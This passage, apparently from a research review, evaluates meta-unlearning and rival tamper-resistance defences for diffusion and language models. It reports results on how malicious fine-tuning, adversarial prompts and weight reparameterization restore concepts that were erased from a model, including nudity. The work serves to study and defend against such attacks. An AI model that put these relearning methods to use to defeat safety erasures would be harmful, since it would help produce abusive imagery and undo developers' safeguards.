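| LAION detector | 42.29 | 11.30 → 36.42 → 49.86 | 4.79 → 13.00 → 39.67 |

All three detectors show much slower relearning in the first 50 steps with meta-unlearning, but their results differ more over 300 steps. The rise over that longer run is 33% smaller with meta-unlearning on the nudity detector, but only 17% smaller on the safety checker and 10% smaller on LAION's detector. On the LAION scale, the meta-unlearned model ends up almost as harmful as the original model before erasure. ESD-f-3 is one of the method's best cases, so the long-run advantage seems to depend considerably on the choice of detector.

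### Image quality before fine-tuning

To check that the released models still worked normally, the team generated images for 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They computed the CLIP score and the FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. A higher CLIP score and a lower FID are better.

| Method | FID, plain | FID, meta | CLIP, plain | CLIP, meta |
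|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 16.01 | 16.98 | 30.32 | 30.20 |
| ESD-u-3 | 20.52 | 19.98 | 29.65 | 29.86 |
| ESD-f-3 | 21.38 | 18.54 | 30.00 | 29.93 |
| SDD | 21.12 | 21.78 | 29.27 | 30.61 |
| UCE | 17.59 | 19.20 | 31.01 | 31.25 |
| RECE | 17.47 | 18.19 | 30.70 | 30.23 |

The original model has an FID of 16.71 and a CLIP score of 31.09. Meta-unlearning worsens FID for four methods and improves it for two, while some CLIP scores rise and others fall. UCE's FID worsens most, by 1.61, which is consistent with its second training stage having no term to protect other abilities. These changes are small. For comparison, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports an FID of 233.31 for one nudity-erased model, whose images looked alike whatever the prompt.

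Meta-unlearning therefore does little general harm before fine-tuning. But COCO covers a wide range of scenes, so an average over all of them could hide damage to a narrow group of related concepts, such as bare arms or swimwear.

### Does the model destroy itself?

The evidence for self-destruction is a single series of images. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the UCE-based model on HRM-s for 1 to 12 steps and generated images for the word "woman" along the way. After one step, the image has no human features. Over later steps, the model regains some ability to generate women, but the quality stays fairly low.

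The first image looks like self-destruction, but the damage is greatest at the start of fine-tuning and partly reverses within 12 steps. Under the linear approximation behind the method, it should build up as fine-tuning continues. Training on pictures of women probably repairs the damage. After 50 steps on the same images, the detector found nudity in 18.31% of this model's outputs, so the model was producing at least some bodies that the detector could recognise.

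The series also starts at step 1, so it has no picture for the same word before fine-tuning, and there is no matching series from a model with plain UCE. In separate samples made before fine-tuning, meta-unlearned models draw a woman about as well as those with plain unlearning, so the loss is probably real, but the paper doesn't measure it. The FID and CLIP scores all come from before fine-tuning. Measuring them again afterwards, on prompts about people, would have shown how much damage malicious fine-tuning does and whether it lasts.

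### Fine-tuning on harmless images

Meta-unlearning does well on the CLEAN set, which tests accidental relearning. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the plain models scored between 6.34 and 26.76, and the meta-unlearned ones between 2.82 and 7.75. Fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 8.2 points without meta-unlearning and 4.1 with it. Plain UCE's count of nude images rose from 24 to 38, even though fine-tuning had barely weakened UCE's erasures in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests. With meta-unlearning, the count rose from 2 to 6.

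A defence that destroyed the model during harmless fine-tuning would be of little use, so the team fine-tuned SDXL, a larger model in the Stable Diffusion family, on CLEAN for 100 steps and generated images for benign prompts. The meta-unlearned models kept their image quality in the samples shown. This answers the simplest version of the worry that self-destruction would harm legitimate users.

The experiments don't cover the harder case of legitimate images closer to the forget set. CLEAN contains no people, and the paper has no test with faces, fashion photographs or medical images.

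### Changing the settings

Gao and colleagues report three further experiments in the supplement to the conference version, presented at ICCV in October 2025. In one, they varied the number of simulated fine-tuning steps, $M$, for ESD-u-3.

| $M$ | FID before fine-tuning | CLIP score before fine-tuning | Nudity score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.52 | 29.65 | 26.76 |
| 3 | 19.72 | 30.36 | 28.17 |
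| 5 | 17.92 | 30.98 | 32.39 |

More simulated steps ($M$) gave better images but weaker resistance. The nudity score rises by only two images from $M=1$ to $M=3$, and by eight from $M=1$ to $M=5$. The weaker resistance is surprising because the method is supposed to work by anticipating fine-tuning, and the supplement contains no explanation.

The FID of 20.52 and CLIP score of 29.65 given for $M=1$ also don't match the main results, where they belong to plain ESD-u-3 and the meta-unlearned model has 19.98 and 29.86. The nudity score of 26.76 doesn't show which model was measured, because it appears in the main results for both the meta-unlearned model (after 200 and 300 steps on HRM-m) and the plain one (after 50). If someone only copied the two quality figures from the wrong row, the trend still holds, since 19.98 and 29.86 would still be the worst of the three.

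The second experiment varied the weights of the erasure loss ($\gamma_1$) and the meta objective ($\gamma_2$) for ESD-u-1. Each entry gives the nudity score before and after malicious fine-tuning, with the rise in brackets.

| $\gamma_1:\gamma_2$ | 300 training steps | 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 12.68 → 22.54 (+9.86) | 7.04 → 21.13 (+14.09) |
| 1:1 | 10.56 → 25.35 (+14.79) | 6.34 → 21.83 (+15.49) |
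| 10:1 | 8.45 → 28.17 (+19.72) | 6.34 → 22.54 (+16.20) |

The column for 300 steps has perhaps the paper's best evidence that the meta objective does more than deepen the erasure. The model trained with the most weight on this objective started with the highest nudity score and finished with the lowest, and its score rose half as much as that of the model with the least weight. After 1,000 training steps, the three settings hardly differ.

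These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where meta-unlearned ESD-u-1 starts at 0.00. The lowest starting score among the six models here is 6.34. The model trained with equal weights for 1,000 steps scores 6.34 and 21.83, exactly what plain ESD-u-1 scores before fine-tuning and after 100 steps on HRM-m. The main experiments used a smaller $\gamma_2$ of 0.05, but in this table lowering the relative weight of the meta objective doesn't bring the starting score near zero.

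The third experiment compared optimisers for ESD-u-3. The nudity score after malicious fine-tuning was 26.76 with plain gradient descent, 26.06 with momentum and 25.35 with Adam, a difference of two images between the highest and lowest. It is unclear from the supplement whether the optimiser changed in the simulated fine-tuning or the real one. If it was the real one, the result eases the concern that Adam would cancel out the small gradients the defence relies on. The result would be more convincing with Adam scores for the model with plain erasure, which would show whether meta-unlearning keeps its advantage.

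### Adversarial prompts

A user can also try to recover a concept without changing the weights, by searching for prompts that get past the erasure. RECE was designed to resist such prompts, and Gao and colleagues tested whether meta-unlearning weakens that resistance. Of 142 prompts, 92 (64.79%) succeeded against plain RECE and 89 (62.68%) against the meta-unlearned version. Gong and colleagues, who developed RECE, had reported 65.49% for the plain version, which is one more success.

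Meta-unlearning thus leaves RECE's resistance unchanged, which is all the team set out to show. That resistance is not high, since nearly two in three attacks succeed. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports a 21.13% success rate for the same kind of attack on a model whose text encoder was trained against adversarial prompts. That model had an FID of 19.34.

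### Results without numbers

For SDXL, the paper shows only sample images. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on HRM-m, the plain ESD-u-1 and UCE models generated nudity again, while the meta-unlearned ones did not. The team also used ESD-u-1 to erase two cartoon characters, SpongeBob and Snoopy, and the styles of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the plain models reproduced the erased character or style and the meta-unlearned ones did not.

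These pictures suggest that the method isn't specific to nudity or to one model, but they can't show how often it fails, because nobody counted the failures. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on HRM-m, the meta-unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had nudity scores between 10.56 and 45.07, so even a model that had relearned a good deal could easily produce a few clean samples.

Each comparison in the experiments is between an erasure method and the same method with the meta objective added. The experiments don't include a rival defence against fine-tuning, and only later papers compared meta-unlearning with other tamper-resistant models.

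## Does this kind of defence hold up in later tests on image and language models?

Two later papers compare meta-unlearning with rival defences for image models. Both find that it reduces relearning but that a rival does better in at least some tests. Each team was proposing one of those rivals. Both teams fine-tuned on harmless images, so their comparisons don't cover the malicious fine-tuning that meta-unlearning mainly targets. Researchers have put similar defences for language models through much tougher tests, and most failed.

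### Projection instead of simulation

Projected gradient unlearning (PGU), the method of Aladawi and colleagues, also strengthens a model after erasure, but it doesn't simulate fine-tuning. The developer first chooses a few "retain concepts" that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. The developer then runs the model on random noise with these concepts as prompts and records the inputs $r$ to each layer. Summing the products $r^\top r$ gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which those inputs are largest. The developer keeps enough eigenvectors to cover a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total, usually between 50% and 90%, and collects them in a matrix $M$.

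Then come 100 more training steps. If ESD did the erasing, these steps continue it. With UCE, they train the model on the retain concepts. Before each update, the algorithm removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along the recorded directions:

$$g\leftarrow g-gMM^\top$$

An update at right angles to a layer's inputs doesn't change the layer's response to them, so the extra training can strengthen the erasure without damaging the concepts the model is meant to keep.

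Contrary to what Aladawi and colleagues say, the projection does not guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. It applies only to the developer's own 100 updates, and anyone who downloads the model can move its weights in any direction. Only experiments can show how much protection the method gives, and with ESD some of it may come from the 100 extra steps of erasure. A run without the projection would settle this, but their ablation does not include one, since it starts at $\gamma=0.3$.

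Golf balls took longer to return when the developer used visual lookalikes as retain concepts than when they used other sports balls. This fits the idea that concepts return through their neighbours, and suggests that neighbours are things with a similar shape and texture, whatever their category.

For the comparison with meta-unlearning, the team used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style and golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the model on a series of other concepts, starting with the closest, and tested it at checkpoints C0 to C9. A concept counted as revived if a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's.

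| | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, first revival | C6 | none | C7 |
| Van Gogh, highest detection rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball, first revival | C1 | C4 | none |
| Golf ball, highest detection rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Extra training time | – | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Graphics memory | – | about 12 GB | over 40 GB |

The golf-ball result is good evidence for meta-unlearning. It comes from a separate team and concerns a kind of concept for which Gao and colleagues published no figures. Without a defence, the golf-ball concept came back almost at once. The Van Gogh result is closer than it looks from the revival points, because 35.2% and 28.6% lie on either side of the 30% threshold.

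Aladawi and colleagues attribute the split to how a network stores each concept. In their explanation, a style is spread over many layers and can return by many routes, so a simulation will miss some of them, while an object is more concentrated and its return is easier to anticipate. This explanation is plausible, but two concepts and one erasure method are not enough to establish it. The PGU figures also use the best $\gamma$ for each concept. With the recommended default of 0.7, golf balls returned at C3.

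The comparison doesn't test the team's objection that self-destruction does not distinguish malicious from legitimate fine-tuning. It measures whether the erased concept came back, but not how well the meta-unlearned model learned the new ones. Gao and colleagues' test on harmless images addresses only the simplest version of the objection, because it left out images close to the erased concept. Aladawi and colleagues' series would have suited a test of the harder case, because it begins with the concepts closest to the erased one.

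### Simulating many kinds of fine-tuning

ResAlign, the defence of Li and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning as meta-unlearning does, but varies the details each time. It picks one of three learning rates, one of two optimisers, and between 5 and 30 training steps. It also chooses between training all the weights and using LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. The simulated data include both harmless and explicit images. The ablation described earlier showed that most of ResAlign's benefit came from this variety.

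Li and colleagues fine-tuned the defended models for 200 steps on harmless images, then tested them on 931 sexual prompts from I2P. The training images came from either DreamBench++, which has pictures of people and artworks, or DiffusionDB, which has images made by Stable Diffusion users. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a detector flagged, which is 35.98% for the original model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
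|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.77 | 16.61 | 22.09 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.83 | 10.38 | 29.75 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| LCFDSD | 7.88 | 22.38 | 24.74 |
| IMMA | not given | 7.52 | 13.21 |
| Meta-unlearning | not given | 11.28 | 15.15 |
| ResAlign | 0.14 | 1.86 | 6.87 |

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, and IMMA is an older defence that, like meta-unlearning, simulates fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, meta-unlearning scores about a third lower than plain ESD on both datasets. Without its score before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of that gap comes from slower relearning and how much from a lower starting score.

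Li and colleagues write that meta-unlearning beats every baseline in their main comparison, but AdvUnlearn does slightly better on DreamBench++. In their separate test of RECE, it beats meta-unlearning on both datasets, even though RECE has no protection against fine-tuning. RECE was also the most resistant method in Gao and colleagues' experiments, with or without meta-unlearning. The choice of erasure method may therefore matter as much as the defence added to it.

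ResAlign's large lead doesn't seem to come from familiar data. Its simulations used other images from DiffusionDB but none from DreamBench++, yet its lead over meta-unlearning is proportionally bigger on DreamBench++. Part of the lead comes from a harsher erasure method. By default, ResAlign directly maximises the model's error on explicit images, which can make it produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures when prompted for explicit content. When Li and colleagues used ESD's gentler loss instead, the scores after fine-tuning rose to 8.20 and 11.82. Those runs used LoRA, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table, but they suggest a much smaller advantage over meta-unlearning.

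The team gives two reasons for meta-unlearning's weaker results. One is that it uses the first-order shortcut, which leaves out the Hessian. This is doubtful, since Gao and colleagues' algorithm differentiates through those steps, and Aladawi and colleagues also describe it as a second-order method. The other reason, that meta-unlearning always simulates the same kind of fine-tuning, has better support. Li and colleagues trained versions of ResAlign that simulated only one kind and tested them on both:

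| Simulated in training | Tested with full fine-tuning | Tested with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning only | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| LoRA only | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Both | 3.0 | 5.1 |

Each version was two to three times as harmful after the kind of fine-tuning it hadn't been trained against as after the kind it had. Training against both kinds nearly eliminated the difference, and that version also resisted two other methods that weren't simulated in its training, with scores of 5.4 and 3.6.

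The two papers report different training times for meta-unlearning. Li and colleagues measured 725 minutes for meta-unlearning and 58 minutes for ResAlign. Their meta-unlearning figure is about six times that of Aladawi and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference, but meta-unlearning was the slowest method in both comparisons.

There is also better evidence for ResAlign than for meta-unlearning that legitimate users can still adapt the model. Li and colleagues trained it to produce a new dog, an art style, Pokémon drawings and particular people's faces. On the faces, its images scored 0.583 for similarity to the reference pictures, compared with 0.611 for the original model, and only 0.5% of its outputs for sexual prompts were inappropriate.

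Deliberate relearning remains a problem. In one test that used only explicit images, the figure rose to about 24%, or two-thirds of the original model's figure. Li and colleagues think perfect resistance to such training is very difficult and perhaps impossible, because an adversary can teach the erased concept as a new subject.

### Other defences for image models

LCFDSD, a defence from 2024, is meant to push the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless images apart, so that learning one does not help with the other. It did badly in Li and colleagues' tests, which applied it to an ESD model. After harmless fine-tuning, it produced more inappropriate images than ESD alone. Its general image quality was also much worse, with an FID of 47.21 compared with 16.88 for ESD. LCFDSD was designed to resist fine-tuning on harmful images, which may partly explain the result.

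*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training on safe images and scrambling the model's internal response to the unwanted concept. This kept Van Gogh's style from returning for about 600 steps, while a plain ESD model had relearned it by step 100. In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) add a decoder that corrupts unsafe images. They claim resistance only to the fine-tuning attacks they evaluated.

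### The record in language models

The text method most similar to meta-unlearning is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024. Like meta-unlearning, it simulates tampering during training and adjusts the original weights so that a safeguard still works afterwards.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, gave TAR and other defences a much harder test than any image defence has faced. They attacked 21 language models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that succeed only by badly damaging the model's general abilities. A grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were.

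Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 8 of those 27 points were lost to answers in the wrong format, and the rest to wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

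The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With carefully tuned settings, a version of TAR reduced the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22, and another defence, Booster, reduced it from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, scores with both defences were still 0.82 or more on every model. Meta-unlearning shows a milder version of this pattern, with its largest advantage early in fine-tuning.

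Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and reached a similar conclusion. Adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but in other teams' tests the best result is only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. They also note that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of tampering. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

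### The same model with different weights

Soon after meta-unlearning appeared, a reader commenting on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) suggested Gao and colleagues' paper as a promising approach. A sceptical commenter replied that "in LLMs all attempts at meta-unlearning have failed", giving some protection only under particular parameterizations. The commenter admitted to not knowing diffusion models well, but wouldn't put much weight on the results without tests under other parameterizations. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant said that TAR fails against LoRA but could probably be adapted by adding LoRA to its simulations. ResAlign's results with LoRA support both claims. A commenter on another post, *Unlearning needs to be more selective*, described weakness against unfamiliar attacks as a broader trend among meta-learning methods.

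A parameterization is a way of writing a model's function as a set of weights, and many different sets can give exactly the same function. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show why this matters for relearning in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Suppose a model receives $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. The harmful skill is to output $x$ itself, and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$.

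With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always zero and contains no information about $x$, yet one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and restores the skill. With $a=b=0$, the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero too, so gradient descent never changes either parameter and the model never relearns the skill. Removing all information about $x$ from the output therefore cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

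This supports the basic idea of meta-unlearning, which tries to shape how the model will respond to training as well as what it can do now. The model with $a=b=0$ is an extreme case of the plateau that meta-unlearning looks for. But Rosati and colleagues' analysis also shows that such a plateau can depend on the parameterization. If someone rewrites the weights by a linear transformation $A$ that leaves the function unchanged, gradient descent behaves as if the original model were following

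$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),\qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $P$ stretches some directions and shrinks others.

In the approximation behind meta-unlearning, this replaces $\|g_F\|_2^2$ with $g_F^\top Pg_F$, and $g_F^\top g_R$ with $g_F^\top Pg_R$. In the earlier example, the gradients after meta-unlearning were (0.6, 0.8) and (2, −4), and their dot product was −2. If $P$ multiplies the first direction by 4 and the second by a quarter, the product becomes +4. Training on the erased concept would then improve the retained abilities instead of harming them. Only some choices of $P$ are possible in a real network, so this weakness is possible but unproven.

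Rosati and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect can be large in practice. Relearning a skill they had removed from a small language model took 280 steps, but only 25 after they rewrote the weights without changing the model's function. They also compared two models with 6.9 billion weights, one of which was trained without certain hazardous biology texts. After the same amount of fine-tuning on questions about that subject, this filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Rewriting the filtered model's weights raised its result to 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. A model can therefore look resistant just because of how its weights are written. Rosati and colleagues stress that filtering and unlearning may still be useful, and that their result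 limits only what removing information can guarantee.

### How far the language evidence carries over

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, and their study leaves out methods that aim to make a model ignorant of the answers. A model that refuses may still know the answer, so an attacker only has to make it willing to respond. Concept erasure aims to remove the ability itself, which could make it harder to undo, but it often falls short of this aim. Roger and a colleague applied unlearning methods to sets of facts in language models, retrained the models on some of those facts and checked whether the others returned. Unlearning appeared to work on invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, because retraining could not recover them. But on three sets of facts learned in pretraining, no method came close to halving the accuracy on the facts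 left out of the retraining. Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar result in image models, where fine-tuning on ten celebrities revived a hundred others.

Image models may be harder to protect in one respect. An attacker who wants to restore lost facts to a language model generally needs either those facts or some trace of them in the weights, while a few pictures of the subject are enough with a diffusion model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

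Of the findings from language models, the weakness of narrow simulation probably transfers best to image models, because ResAlign shows it there directly. The dependence on parameterization probably transfers well too, because it follows from how gradient descent works and not from anything particular to text. The numbers transfer less well. The effect of a step depends on the learning rate and the amount of data, so "dozens of steps" for a language model does not predict how long an image model will last. The way of testing could still be applied to image models, where Gao and colleagues fine-tuned at a single learning rate and neither of the later comparisons searched for the settings that would defeat meta-unlearning fastest.
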